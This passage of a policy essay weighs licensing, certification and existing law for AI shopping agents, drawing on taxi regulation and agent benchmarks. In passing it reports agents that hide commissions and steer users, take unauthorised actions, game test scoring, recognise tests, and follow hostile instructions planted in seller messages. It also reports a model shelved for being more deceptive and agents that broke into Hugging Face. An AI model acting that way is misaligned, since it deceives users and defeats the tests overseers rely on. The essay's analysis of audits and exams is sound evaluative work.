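Finally, the FTC could deregister the provider. Every agent the company offers would then lose its guaranteed access, including those that had behaved well, and millions of users might have to find a replacement. A regulator will hesitate to do this to a large company. Transport for London refused to renew Uber's licence in 2017 and again in 2019, but Uber kept operating while it appealed, and the courts granted it a new licence both times. The threat was still useful, because Uber changed its management and safety procedures to win the appeals.

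A deregistered provider might not need the platforms' permission. Some agents control the user's own browser, so the website appears to be dealing with the user directly. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill does not address this design. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over an agent that shopped on its site in roughly this way. Unless Congress addresses these agents, a provider that dislikes the duties could skip the register and operate through users' browsers.

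### People who run their own agents

The draft also treats any user who runs an agent "on the user's own behalf and not on behalf of any other user" as a provider. A programmer who sets up free software at home to reorder groceries from a large marketplace would therefore have to register with the FTC. He would also owe himself a duty of care that he could not waive, and would have to keep records to give himself on request.

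Taxi licensing does not extend this far. A woman who drives herself to the airport needs an ordinary driving licence, because she could injure other people, but not a taxi licence. Taxi rules protect passengers, and the programmer has none. The clause also fits poorly with the rest of the bill, which assumes, on Davis Wright Tremaine's reading of the introduced version, that consumers will get their agents from third parties.

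There are still two reasons to include a hobbyist who runs his own agent. Only registered providers have a right to use the platforms' interfaces, so without the clause a marketplace could admit OpenAI's agents and shut out his. His agent could also harm others, for instance by flooding a site with requests after a configuration error. These reasons justify identifying him and holding him to security standards, but not imposing a duty of loyalty to himself. A short registration form that gave him the same right of access would be enough, and the FTC would not have to evaluate every hobbyist within 180 days.

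### Licensing the activity

British financial law avoids this problem by regulating only what people do as a business. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, anyone who carries on a regulated activity in the United Kingdom "by way of business" needs authorisation, unless an exemption applies. A company therefore needs authorisation to manage other people's savings, but someone who uses software to manage her own does not.

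The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of financial firms, applies the same principle to AI. The activity determines whether a company needs authorisation, whatever technology it uses. The FCA kept to this approach in the July 2026 Mills Review of AI in retail financial services and in the expectations it published in November.

If an agent helping a user with her savings explains how a pension works, its provider probably does not need authorisation. If the agent recommends that she buy a particular fund, the provider is probably giving investment advice, which is a regulated activity. Placing the order for her or sending the money from her bank account may each require a further permission. A human adviser's firm would face the same questions.

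FCA authorisation is a licence in Friedman's full sense. An applicant has to show that it has adequate resources, suitable managers and a sound business model, and the FCA can turn it down.

| | California permit, 2013 | AI AGENT Act, June draft | UK financial authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs it | Companies that match passengers with drivers through an app | Anyone who offers or runs an agent that uses a large platform's interface | Businesses that carry on a regulated financial activity |
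| Check before work starts | The company applies for a permit and checks its own drivers | The provider may declare its own compliance | The FCA assesses resources, managers and business model |
| Working without it | Illegal | Platforms may shut the agent out, and the FTC may seek penalties | A crime, with up to two years in prison |

The British approach needs no legal definition of an AI agent, so it should survive changes in the technology better than Warner's bill. But it covers only the activities on the list. Booking a hotel is not on it, so the agent in the Lisbon example would fall under general consumer law. General-purpose agents can also move easily from an unlisted activity to a listed one. A user might ask for an explanation of index funds and, two messages later, tell the agent to buy one. The provider would then need either authorisation or a reliable way to make its agent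 refuse.

### Whether self-attestation screens anyone out

Critics of Warner's approach can rightly object that a dishonest provider will sign a declaration as readily as an honest one. The FTC's experience with an earlier scheme supports this objection. From 2000, American companies could receive personal data from the European Union if they declared that they followed the Safe Harbor privacy principles. The FTC was responsible for acting against false declarations, but it did not bring its first case until 2009.

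A register that screens out nobody could even do harm if users trust it. The Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026), which accompanied the introduced bill, promises a registry of "trusted, secure AI agents". CyberScoop's *Warner bill would create federally vetted list for secure, trustworthy AI agents* goes further by calling the list vetted. A user who read either would reasonably assume that someone had tested the agents on the list, though for up to 180 days, possibly nobody would have.

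Supporters can answer that the declaration serves to identify the company responsible and commit it to specific duties, so the FTC has to prove only that the company broke them. Like Friedman's numbered list of cab drivers, it makes wrongdoers easier to find without keeping them out. This gives companies such as OpenAI or Amazon good reason to comply, because they have assets and customers to lose. But it does little about a shell company that registers, collects card details for two months and disappears. Nothing in the draft stops the same people from registering again under another name.

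*Agents, Inc* (March 2026), by Kevin Werbach, a professor at the Wharton School, proposes a three-tier registry with bonds. A bond is money that a company puts up in advance, or pays an insurer to guarantee, and can lose if it breaks the rules. This makes a false declaration expensive even for a company with no other assets. An insurer that guarantees a bond may have to pay, so it has a reason to investigate the applicant, which would provide some of the screening that self-attestation lacks.

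The provider in the coffee machine example earned about $5.6 million from its breach, so a $100,000 bond would not have deterred it. A $6 million bond would have deterred it, but would also keep out almost every start-up. A sensible bond would therefore grow with the amount that users spend through the agent. Tiers allow a similar adjustment, because a registry can require more of some entrants than of others.

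Independent audits are another remedy. Sammy's Law, a bill on software that helps parents protect children online, would also require providers to register with the FTC. According to PolicyRisk's *Sammy's Law*, the bill would require a yearly independent audit, whereas certification under Warner's bill would be voluntary.

It is less clear what an auditor could find. Goodman argues that the methods needed to govern agents as the bill envisages do not yet exist. When several agents interact, for example, it can be impossible to trace a bad outcome to one of them. She does not think this rules out the approach, because legal requirements can push companies and standards bodies to develop better methods. An auditor can also learn a lot without knowing the agent's reasons. As in the tests for hidden sponsorship described earlier, an auditor could run a thousand mock purchases, vary only which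 seller pays a commission, and compare the agent's choices.

Such an audit covers the agent only as it was on the day of the test. If a certifier assessed the coffee machine agent in January and the provider changed its system prompt in March, the provider would still have the presumption of compliance in April. The FTC could write rules that suspend the presumption after any major change until the certifier has repeated its tests.

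The FTC could also reserve self-attestation for agents that can do little damage. The draft permits self-attestation but doesn't require it, and lets the FTC set special terms for settings that raise particular risks to privacy, money or personal safety. The FTC could, for example, accept a provider's declaration for a small grocery agent but require an outside assessment before a widely used agent gained access to bank accounts.

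## The case against creating a new licence

Licensing an agent or its provider costs money before the agent has done any work. Suppose an outside assessment costs €200,000. A provider with ten million users can recover that by charging each user two cents, while a provider with 5,000 users needs €40 from each and may never launch. Opponents of a new licence argue that courts, regulators, ratings and voluntary certificates can give users most of the same protection for less.

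Some opponents of a new licence say that no law is needed, because providers that treat users badly will lose them. Others say only that existing law is enough, including the licences that doctors and banks must already hold. These claims lead to different results, though people often merge them. Suppose the agent that booked the Lisbon hotel favoured hotels that paid commission. On the first view, the user would have to find this out herself and switch providers, while on the second, a regulator would sue the provider for deceiving her.

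People who call for existing law to be enforced can also want new law. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC until January 2025, called for enforcement of existing law in September 2026, according to Common Dreams' *AI Firms Can and Must Face Liability for 'Dangerous, Unvetted Products'* (2026). By October she was also asking Congress to help regulate AI, as ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026) reported.

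### Certificates and ratings

Friedman preferred certificates to licences. A licence gives customers no more information than a certificate and adds only a ban on hiring anyone unlicensed. In his view, this ban protects customers only from their own decisions.

Certification lets users decide when they need a certified AI agent, whereas a licence imposes the same pass-or-fail decision on everyone. A user may be happy to let a free, uncertified agent find her a restaurant but insist on a certified one for her savings. Different certificates can also cover different qualities. One might show that an agent resists instructions planted on web pages, and another that its provider takes no commission.

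Ratings from users are cheaper still, but they cover only what users can see. The Lisbon user can report that her room was quiet, but she has no way of knowing whether the agent left out a better hotel. Ratings based on tests avoid this weakness. Euro NCAP, a body backed by European governments and motoring clubs, has crash-tested new cars since 1997 and published the results as star ratings. Manufacturers now design cars to earn five stars, though no law requires them to. But cars must also meet a legal minimum before they go on sale, so Euro NCAP is better evidence for adding ratings to prior approval than for replacing it.

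A market in certificates for AI agents has begun to form, though its customers are mostly businesses. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that arranges insurance for agents, published a standard called AIUC-1 in 2025. Its requirements cover data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. An outside auditor checks the provider's controls, and testers try to make the agent leak data, produce harmful output or invent facts. They repeat the tests at least every quarter, which works better for agents that get updated than a yearly exam would.

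Loyalty to the user is not among the six headings. A bank that buys a customer service agent wants to know whether it will leak account details, and has no objection if it favours the bank's own products. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, also from 2025, similarly serves shops. It lets a shop confirm that Visa has approved a visiting agent, which helps against fraud but does not show that the agent makes good purchases.

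Insurers are divided over whether to cover AI. Armilla, a Canadian company, began selling cover through Lloyd's of London in 2025 for losses that occur when an AI tool performs worse than it did when Armilla assessed it. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for much of the American insurance industry, introduced optional clauses in January 2026 that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. A provider whose policy has such a clause must carry the risk itself or buy separate cover, and the seller will want evidence that the agent works. This gives providers a real incentive to test their agents, but insurers lose money only when somebody claims, so they have little reason to look for harm that users never notice.

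### Airwaves, alehouses and open models

A ban also needs someone to enforce it. In *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (Brookings, 2024), Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission from 2013 to 2017, doubts that anyone could enforce one on AI.

The FCC oversees more than three million licences to use the airwaves. Two stations on the same frequency drown each other out, so the right to transmit is scarce. Open AI models, which their developers release for anyone to download, run and modify, are not scarce in this way, because one person's copy does not interfere with another's. Wheeler concludes that licensing the biggest developers would enrich them while missing everyone who uses an open model. Even the FCC has trouble stopping people who broadcast without a licence. One pirate station it closed while Wheeler was chairman consisted of a laptop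 and an off-the-shelf transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. Someone running an AI model without a licence would need only the laptop.

But scarcity is only one reason for licensing. Wheeler's own history of licences includes an English law of 1552 that required alehouses to be licensed in order to control disorder. London licenses taxi drivers without limiting their number. Pirate agents would also be easier to exclude than pirate models, because a model can run on its owner's laptop, while a shopping agent has to reach a shop, which can check a register before letting it in. Agents that work through the user's own browser would be harder to exclude, and they are a hard case for Warner's bill too.

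Wheeler was responding to a proposal by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, to license only the most capable models. He wants a new federal agency to set standards for the effects of AI and enforce them against everyone. His example is Tickle Me Elmo, a talking toy that had to meet the FCC's limits on radio signals, however its maker designed it. But nobody could lawfully sell a toy that failed to meet those limits, so in practice the standard worked much like a licence for the product.

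### Who answers for an agent under American law

The FTC's current chair, Andrew Ferguson, wants to try existing law first. At a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, he said this was not the time for new laws, but that new powers might be worth considering if product liability and consumer protection law proved insufficient (Zweifel-Keegan, *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*). Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that he also distrusts the AI companies that ask for safety rules, because they are seeking antitrust exemptions at the same time.

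Ferguson regards agents as tools and rejects the idea that they act on their own. WCBM's *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that "the man who wielded the hammer" should suffer the consequences. He was talking about security incidents in which, he said, the agents had done what their companies instructed them to do. The analogy is less helpful for the Lisbon booking because, while only one person swings a hammer, the booking agent followed both the user's request and a system prompt that she could not see.

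The FTC does not need a new law to sue providers that deceive users, because Section 5 of the FTC Act already bans unfair or deceptive practices. A provider would be deceiving users if, for example, it promised them the best deal and then steered them towards hotels that paid it commission. However, the FTC generally cannot seek a civil penalty for a first breach of Section 5, and a 2021 Supreme Court ruling removed its quickest way to obtain refunds. Warner's draft would allow a civil penalty for a first breach.

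Ferguson has also been reluctant to act before anyone is hurt. As a commissioner in 2024, he dissented from an order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews, and the FTC withdrew the order after he became chair. But since the attack on Hugging Face, the FTC has opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, which evaluates AI models. The FTC plans to question executives at leading developers, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers*.

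The White House also prefers lawsuits to new rules, but *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that experts doubt whether US law covers agents that go rogue. For example, Zweifel-Keegan recounts that Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate subcommittee that the main federal hacking statute requires a person to gain access to a computer intentionally. When an agent breaks into a computer, there may be no person who intended it.

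Users can bring their own claims under existing law. Hyperdimensional's *A Legal Framework for AI Agents* argues that judges have settled so many unusual disputes about agents and employees that their rules should extend to software. Its example is a man hired to move furniture who stops to buy packing tape for the job and a lottery ticket for himself, and accidentally hits a car. Courts can work out how much his employer should pay, though the answer depends heavily on the facts. Consumer Reports' *Empowering Consumers with Personal AI Agents* suggests that the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act could sometimes let a user reverse a purchase that exceeded her limit. Both remedies require the user to know that something went wrong.

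### Licences that already exist

Much of the riskiest work an agent could do already requires a licence. Rohit Chopra, who leads California's Business and Consumer Services Agency, said on 16 November 2026 that licensing rules in fields such as medicine and banking still apply when a business uses AI, according to a Reuters report relayed in EconoTimes' *California Agency Considers Court Action Against Companies That Violate State Rules*. The agency's boards and departments enforce state law in health care, financial services, real estate and other professions. In August it announced that it would examine whether businesses were using new technology to provide professional services without the required licences. It is now considering court action but has not named a company. PYMNTS's *State AGs Put Businesses on Notice* (2026) describes how attorneys general in other states are also using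 licensing laws against AI.

Opponents of a new licence have a good answer to the worry about harm that no refund can undo. Existing licensing law generally covers an agent that renews a prescription for a dangerous drug or recommends a ruinous investment. A new licence would mainly extend licensing to shopping, travel and errands, where money can usually make up for a mistake, though there are exceptions, such as a missed visa deadline.

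Existing licences can also be stricter than a new one. Software cannot obtain a doctor's licence, so a state that strictly enforced its medical licensing law could forbid AI prescription renewals. Utah had to waive its rules before Doctronic could try such renewals. Anyone who opposes new licences because they restrict choice should therefore want some existing ones relaxed, as Friedman did.

The old rules were written for other businesses, and their boundaries can look arbitrary when applied to agents. California, for example, requires businesses that sell or arrange air travel to register with its attorney general, but not businesses that book only hotels. A provider whose agent added a flight to the Lisbon booking might have to register for that reason alone.

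### Britain's four regulators

Britain has gone furthest in explaining how existing law applies to agents. The CMA, the FCA, the data protection regulator (ICO) and the communications regulator (Ofcom) work together through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). Their joint statement of 30 October 2026, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026), covers the law on personal AI agents and the work each regulator has under way. On 16 November they wrote to the Chancellor and three other ministers, setting out what the regulators expect of companies that bring such agents to market (DRCF, 2026).

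Among other things, they expect companies to talk to them early. The letter, quoted in *Latest Agentic Score* (Loosemore, 2026), complains that engagement "has not been consistently early or open". Talking before launch is a mild form of advance scrutiny, but a company can generally skip it without breaking the law, unless its agent does work that needs FCA authorisation.

The CMA's more specific guidance gives the example of a comparison service whose AI agent looks for the cheapest deals. It advises the business to disclose how much of the market the agent searched, how it ranks the results and any links with suppliers. A provider that followed this advice would tell the Lisbon user about the commission. Since April 2025 the CMA has been able to fine businesses that break consumer law up to 10% of their worldwide turnover without going to court. British users therefore already have much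 of the protection against hidden commissions that Warner's bill would give Americans.

The ICO has obtained some changes using its existing powers. *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?* (Heaton, 2026) reports that the ICO announced in October that ten large AI developers had changed how they handle personal data or promised to. The ICO also made enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta about agents that had bypassed safeguards in tests. *AI agents* (Neely, 2026) notes that the ICO has not found anyone in breach. The regulator concedes that developers' current training methods are technically hard to reconcile with data protection law, and has raised the problem with the government.

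Consumer law also does little to help people whose agents deal with the state. Loosemore, a former deputy director of the Government Digital Service, complains that no senior official has published a position on agents that use public services for citizens. If an agent makes a mistake in a benefits claim, the claimant may lose months of income, and there is no purchase to refund.

### Losses that nobody reports

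Ratings, lawsuits and insurance claims all depend on someone noticing a problem. The users who lost €8 a booking to hidden commissions, €16 million in total, did not notice. The CMA's *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026) warns that steering could become even less visible as agents learn more about each user, although it considers harmful steering likely to be unlawful. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* (2026) finds that developers in the United States are not required to disclose such conflicts of interest and have no standard way to do so. It recommends a duty of loyalty, which Congress could impose without creating a licence.

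This objection defeats the claim that no law is needed, because users cannot leave a provider over something they do not know it did. It does less damage to the claim that existing law is enough. Under FTC policy since 1980, a small harm to many people can count as a substantial injury, so the agency already has the power to act on the €8 but lacks a complaint to alert it.

A regulator can look for the loss directly by making test bookings from ordinary accounts and comparing each choice with the best matching offer at that moment. Suppose the overcharge averages €8 but typically varies by about €40 from one booking to the next. A hundred test bookings would give a margin of error of about €8, so the result could be chance. A thousand would narrow the margin to about €2.50. At €20 a test, the regulator would spend €20,000 to uncover a practice that cost users €16 million. It would then have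 to demand the provider's system prompts and commission records, because an agent might also overspend through incompetence.

The CMA already has some of the means to find hidden steering. In a blog post quoted by Shadow AI Watch, it reports investing in "AI and agentic systems to detect breaches of consumer and competition law". It also pays up to £250,000 for information about illegal cartels. A similar reward for exposing hidden steering might persuade the employees who write the system prompts to come forward. These employees know about the commissions without running any tests.

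Independent testing has previously caught cheating that prior approval missed. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed the official American emissions tests because their software detected the test and cut emissions while it lasted. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University drove two of the cars on ordinary roads and measured nitrogen oxides at many times the legal limit. An agent might also recognise a test, so a regulator's test accounts would have to look like those of real customers. That is difficult when agents remember their users, because a new account has no history and a provider could steer only customers who had stopped checking the agent's work.

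Records from real users would help if they included the offers that the agent rejected. Ferguson has said that "audit trails tell the real story", and Zweifel-Keegan infers that companies will need detailed logs to defend themselves against the FTC. But a provider that hides commissions would have good reason to keep as few records as possible, and no general American law requires it to record the offers its agent rejected. Congress could require every provider to keep those records without requiring a licence to operate.

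## Do entry exams pick out good drivers and good agents?

A licence for each agent would be only as good as the exam an agent must pass to get it. For 160 years, London has required its taxi drivers to pass a demanding exam, the Knowledge, before they can carry passengers.

### What London's taxi drivers learn

A candidate for the Knowledge of London starts with the Blue Book, a guide to 320 routes across the city. According to Transport for London's *TfL sees growth in applications for world-famous Knowledge of London* (2025), candidates must also learn the streets within six miles of Charing Cross and 6,000 points of interest, such as pubs, clubs and theatres.

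After a written test, candidates take oral exams called appearances, for which they have to dress smartly. The examiner names a starting point and a destination. The candidate has to say where each one is, then describe the most direct route between them without a map, naming each street and turn. The candidate does this several times and comes back for another appearance some weeks later. Candidates who do well move on to stages with shorter gaps between appearances, while those who do badly can drop back a stage.

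This took an average of 5.25 years in 2020. Transport for London had cut the average to three years by 2025, partly by shortening the gaps between appearances. The Mayor of London, quoted in TaxiPoint's *Around 70% of students training to become taxi drivers fail to complete*, put the dropout rate at around 70% and said it had been steady for many years. The pass rate at the oral exam stages fell from 53% in 2019 to 38% in the first nine months of 2025, according to TaxiPoint's *Knowledge of London applicant numbers show PROMISING signs of improvement* (2025). The number of people completing the Knowledge fell from 870 in 2016 to 110 in 2024.

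The number of taxi drivers has fallen too, while the number of private hire drivers, including Uber's, has grown. Private hire drivers also need a licence, but they don't have to pass the Knowledge. The figures below come from Transport for London's *Licensing information* (2025).

| Year | Taxi drivers | Private hire drivers |
|---|---|---|
| 2009/10 | 24,914 | 59,191 |
| 2013/14 | 25,538 | 65,656 |
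| 2016/17 | 24,487 | 117,712 |
| 2020/21 | 20,786 | 105,329 |
| 2024/25 | 16,676 | 106,468 |

TaxiPoint's *IS THERE LIGHT AT THE END OF THE TUNNEL?* (2026) reported that the number of taxi drivers had fallen to 15,938 by May 2026. Uber's arrival in 2012 and the pandemic in 2020 contributed to the decline, but the Knowledge also takes years to pass, which makes it hard to replace drivers who leave. The total fell by 740 between 2023/24 and 2024/25, and only about 110 people qualified, so roughly 850 drivers must have left. Applications have recovered somewhat, from 440 in 2022 to 742 in the first eleven months of 2025.

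A high dropout rate does not show that the Knowledge picks out good drivers. Most dropouts leave early, before examiners learn much about them, and many probably cannot afford years of unpaid study. The exam may do more to train drivers than to select them. Researchers at University College London found that licensed taxi drivers had developed a larger hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory and navigation.

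### What satellite navigation changed

For most of its history, the Knowledge was the best available guarantee that a driver could find an address quickly. Now a phone can give a new driver a good route that accounts for traffic. Passengers can also follow the journey on their own phones and notice a detour.

Local knowledge still helps a trained driver, who can set off at once and knows which side of a station has the taxi rank. According to TaxiPoint, Transport for London tells candidates that digital tools are no substitute for visiting each place, because they need to learn its access points and local restrictions. These advantages might save a few minutes on some trips, but that is a modest benefit for three years of study, and Londoners who book private hire cars already do without them.

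In 2015 New York's taxi commission dropped most of the questions about streets and landmarks from its driver exam and concentrated on safety and the rules of the trade. Drivers had satellite navigation by then. Taxi owners were also losing drivers to Uber, so an easier exam suited them.

An exam can stay difficult long after the skill it tests has lost much of its value. The opposite problem is more likely with AI agents, because an exam that is hard for them may become easy within months.

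Even a driver who knows the shortest route may not take it. Liu, Brynjolfsson and Dowlatabadi (2021), in *Do Digital Platforms Reduce Moral Hazard?*, matched taxi trips in New York with Uber trips between the same places at the same times. On metered airport trips, the taxi drivers, all of whom were licensed, took routes about 8% longer on average than Uber drivers, and the detours were longer still for passengers from out of town. An agent could likewise prove in an exam that it can find the cheapest suitable room, then book a more expensive one that earns its provider a commission.

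### Licensing and the quality of service

Nobody has run an experiment in which some London taxi drivers skip the Knowledge, but economists have studied whether licensing improves quality in other trades.

*Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2020) uses data on about a million requests from an American website where people hire plumbers, painters and other home service professionals. A customer describes a job, receives quotes, and sees each professional's price, ratings and verified licences. The website took time to check each uploaded licence before showing it, so the economists could compare how customers responded to the same professional just before and just after it appeared. Showing the licence made almost no difference to the professional's chances of being hired, whereas ratings and prices mattered a lot.

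They then compared states, because a licence for the same job can be much harder to get in one state than in another. Customers in states with stricter rules received fewer quotes and paid more, but they did not give better ratings and were no more likely to use the website again.

Similarly, *Occupational Licensing of Uber Drivers* (Hall, Hicks and colleagues, 2019) found little sign that stricter licensing produced drivers whom passengers rated more highly. Hall was an economist at Uber, which stood to benefit from that finding. Uber also removes drivers with low ratings, so those who remain will have similar ratings whatever licence they hold.

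Both studies rely largely on what customers notice. A homeowner can rate an electrician's punctuality but not the wiring behind the wall, which is what a licence is supposed to guarantee. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) used a better measure of harm, deaths in childbirth. It found that the midwife licensing laws American states introduced between 1900 and 1940 reduced these deaths by several per cent.

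Many midwives in that period had no formal training, so even a basic requirement could make a difference. An Uber driver already has a driving licence, a navigation app and a rating to protect, so another exam has less to add. Like the midwives' patients, users of AI agents cannot see many of the mistakes. Whether an exam would help also depends on how much agents differ in quality and whether a test can detect the difference.

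### Succeeding on every try

The best-known tests of customer service agents began with *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which simulates service desks for an airline and an online shop. A language model plays the customer, and the agent has to follow a written policy while it looks up and changes records in a database. In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for cheaper versions, but the shop's policy allows either the return or the exchanges, not both. She prefers whichever saves her more money. The agent passes if it returns the bottle, changes nothing else, and tells her that the return would save $54.04 and the exchanges $41.64.

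Language models choose their words partly at random, so an agent can handle this request correctly once and fail the next time. Yao and colleagues therefore proposed a measure called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on all of *k* tries at the same task, averaged across tasks. A tester runs a task *n* times and counts the successes, *c*. The estimate is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from the successes, divided by the number of ways to choose *k* runs from all of them:

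pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

If an agent succeeds in six of eight runs, its score on a single try is 75%. For four tries, there are 15 ways to choose four of the six successful runs and 70 ways to choose any four of the eight, so pass^4 is 15/70, or about 21%.

Programmers often use a less strict measure, pass@k, which is the chance that at least one of *k* tries succeeds. It suits someone who can generate four versions of a program, run them all and keep the one that works, but not a user who wants one plane ticket and can't buy four to keep the best.

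Two agents with the same average score can need different treatment from a regulator. Suppose both score 80% on a single try. The first always completes 80 of 100 tasks and always fails the other 20, so its pass^4 is also 80%. The second has an 80% chance of success at every task, so its pass^4 is only 41%. A regulator could license the first agent for the 80 kinds of task it can do, but could not draw up a safe list for the second, because it may fail at any of them.

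Real agents fall in between. Sierra, which made τ-bench, later added a harder set of banking tasks, in which the agent has to find the right procedures among 698 documents. Sierra's *𝜏-knowledge* (2026) reports that the best model in May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, succeeded on 37.4% of single tries and completed 20.6% of tasks on all four tries. If it had been equally likely to succeed at every task, the second figure would have been about 2%, so it must have done some tasks reliably and failed others nearly every time. The best single-try score in March was 25.5%, so a pass mark set then would have needed revising within weeks.

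Some models in these tests completed the customer's request and then did something else without permission, such as filing a fraud dispute when the customer had only asked for a new card. A human examiner might overlook this as excessive helpfulness, but a user would have to deal with the consequences. Sierra also found that some models with lower overall scores were much more consistent across repeated tries, so ranking agents by average score could put the less dependable one first.

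The airline tasks are easier. OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench* (2026), which covers an updated version of them, lists a top single-try score of 79.9% as of 29 October 2026, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, scored 43.8%, also on a single try.

Some failures are not the agent's fault. In one task the checker looks for the figure "23553", so an agent that reports a saving of $23,552.50 gets no credit. Some passes are also undeserved, because an agent that does nothing passes when the right response is to refuse a request. OpenRouter describes one such task, in which a customer asks to cancel a ticket that the airline's policy does not allow her to cancel. GPT-4o mini refused in one run and cancelled the ticket in another, so an examiner who tested it once could have passed or failed it.

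### Thirty purchases in a row

Small error rates add up for someone who uses an agent often. Suppose an agent gets each purchase right 97% of the time and a user makes 30 purchases a year. If the errors are independent, her chance of a year without one is 0.97³⁰, or about 40%. To give her a 95% chance, the agent would have to be right about 99.83% of the time, or make roughly one error in 585 purchases.

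Errors may not be independent. If the agent fails only when a shop offers a subscription, a user who never buys from such shops will have no trouble, while one who often does will have a lot. The average error rate would be the same in both cases.

Even the newest models are less consistent than their headline scores suggest. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in 136 families of four similar versions. The researchers asked each model every question six times and estimated how often it would answer all four versions in a family correctly on four tries each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row.

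| Model | Correct on a single try | All 16 answers in a family correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

GPT-6.2 Astra leads Claude Opus 5.5 by less than seven percentage points on a single try, but by 29 points when every answer has to be right. On average across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model never answered correctly, and half from questions it answered correctly only some of the time.

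The pattern of errors would make it hard to predict where an agent will fail. A model that got one version of a question wrong was only slightly more likely than chance to get the other three wrong. On one spatial reasoning question, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version but had little trouble with the other three. An examiner who chose one of those three would have passed nearly all the models.

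These figures overstate how often models fail at ordinary tasks, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. The models also had no tools and answered each question in a single turn. An agent booking a trip takes many steps and can go wrong at any of them, though it can sometimes notice and correct a mistake.

The study also gives a reason to doubt exams borrowed from human professions, such as the doctors' licensing exams proposed for clinical AI. People answered the 315 draft questions from which Kelly and colleagues chose a starting question for each of the 136 families. They did best on questions about pictures and worst on reasoning and arithmetic, while models did best on arithmetic and worst on pictures. Exams written for people tend to concentrate on what people find hard. They skip skills that every candidate can be assumed to have,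 such as reading a label correctly, even though a model may need the most testing on those skills.

### Agents that buy in a market

Each τ-bench task is easy to mark because it has exactly one correct outcome. Most shopping tasks have several acceptable outcomes. The Lisbon user could have been happy with any of several hotels, so an examiner would have to judge how good the agent's choice was compared with the rest.

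Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft tried a different kind of test in *Magentic Marketplace*, building an artificial market in which 100 agents acting for customers dealt with 300 agents acting for businesses such as restaurants and building contractors. A customer's agent searched for businesses, asked them for offers, and paid for one. The researchers knew what each customer wanted and what it was worth to her, so they could compare the agent's purchase with the best one available.

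With good search results, the strongest models came close to the best possible outcome. But models tended to accept the first reasonable offer, so answering quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage that offering better quality did. When given longer lists of search results, most agents did not compare more businesses, and some made worse choices. The researchers also let some businesses cheat, for example by inventing awards or planting hostile instructions in their messages. Several models resisted most of these attempts, but GPT-4o and some smaller models could be led to send all their payments to the cheating businesses.

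The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better, so the design of the test will stay useful longer than the scores. An exam in which every seller is honest would miss much of what goes wrong in a real market, where businesses will soon learn that replying first wins orders.

### What a useful exam would need

AI companies already test their own models, and poor results can stop a release. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in tests of alignment, meaning whether it acts as its developers and users intend. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI released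 a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

OpenAI held the model back although no licensing law required it to, which supports those who think new licences are unnecessary. But OpenAI wrote the tests and chose the pass mark, and a company in financial trouble could lower that mark. A public exam would hold every provider to the same standard, and would have to withstand providers with a strong interest in passing.

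The tasks would need to be secret. In December 2025, researchers at Princeton University removed results from their *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard because examples from the test had leaked into one of the agents. Agents may also work out how a test is scored. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that this seemed to be the main aim of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face.

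The Knowledge is a practical example of how to keep an exam fair without giving away the answers. Transport for London now publishes the list of places that examiners may ask about, but candidates do not know which pairs will come up. A training school calculated, in figures published by TaxiPoint, that about 6,400 places give more than 40 million possible questions. A regulator could likewise publish the kinds of booking it tests and keep the combinations secret. Two hundred cities, a hundred sets of dates and fifty sets of preferences would give a million different trips.

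Changing the city and the dates would not be enough, because an agent could learn the general form of the task. Kelly and colleagues found that in 8% of wrong answers, a model had missed the detail that mattered and had instead solved a familiar version of the puzzle or accepted a false premise. Some tasks should therefore include an unexpected condition, such as a hotel that is cheap because its lift is broken, when the user has asked for step-free access. The regulator would also need to replace tasks regularly and make the exam harder as agents improve.

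An entry exam for agents would have to run each task several times and report how often the agent succeeded on every run of a task. This is much easier with software than with drivers. An examiner would need about 1,750 test purchases without a mistake to show with 95% confidence that an agent makes no more than one error in 585 purchases. Those purchases would cost about $1,600 at $0.92 a task, OpenRouter's average cost for Claude Fable 5 on the airline tasks. Writing and marking the tasks would cost far more.

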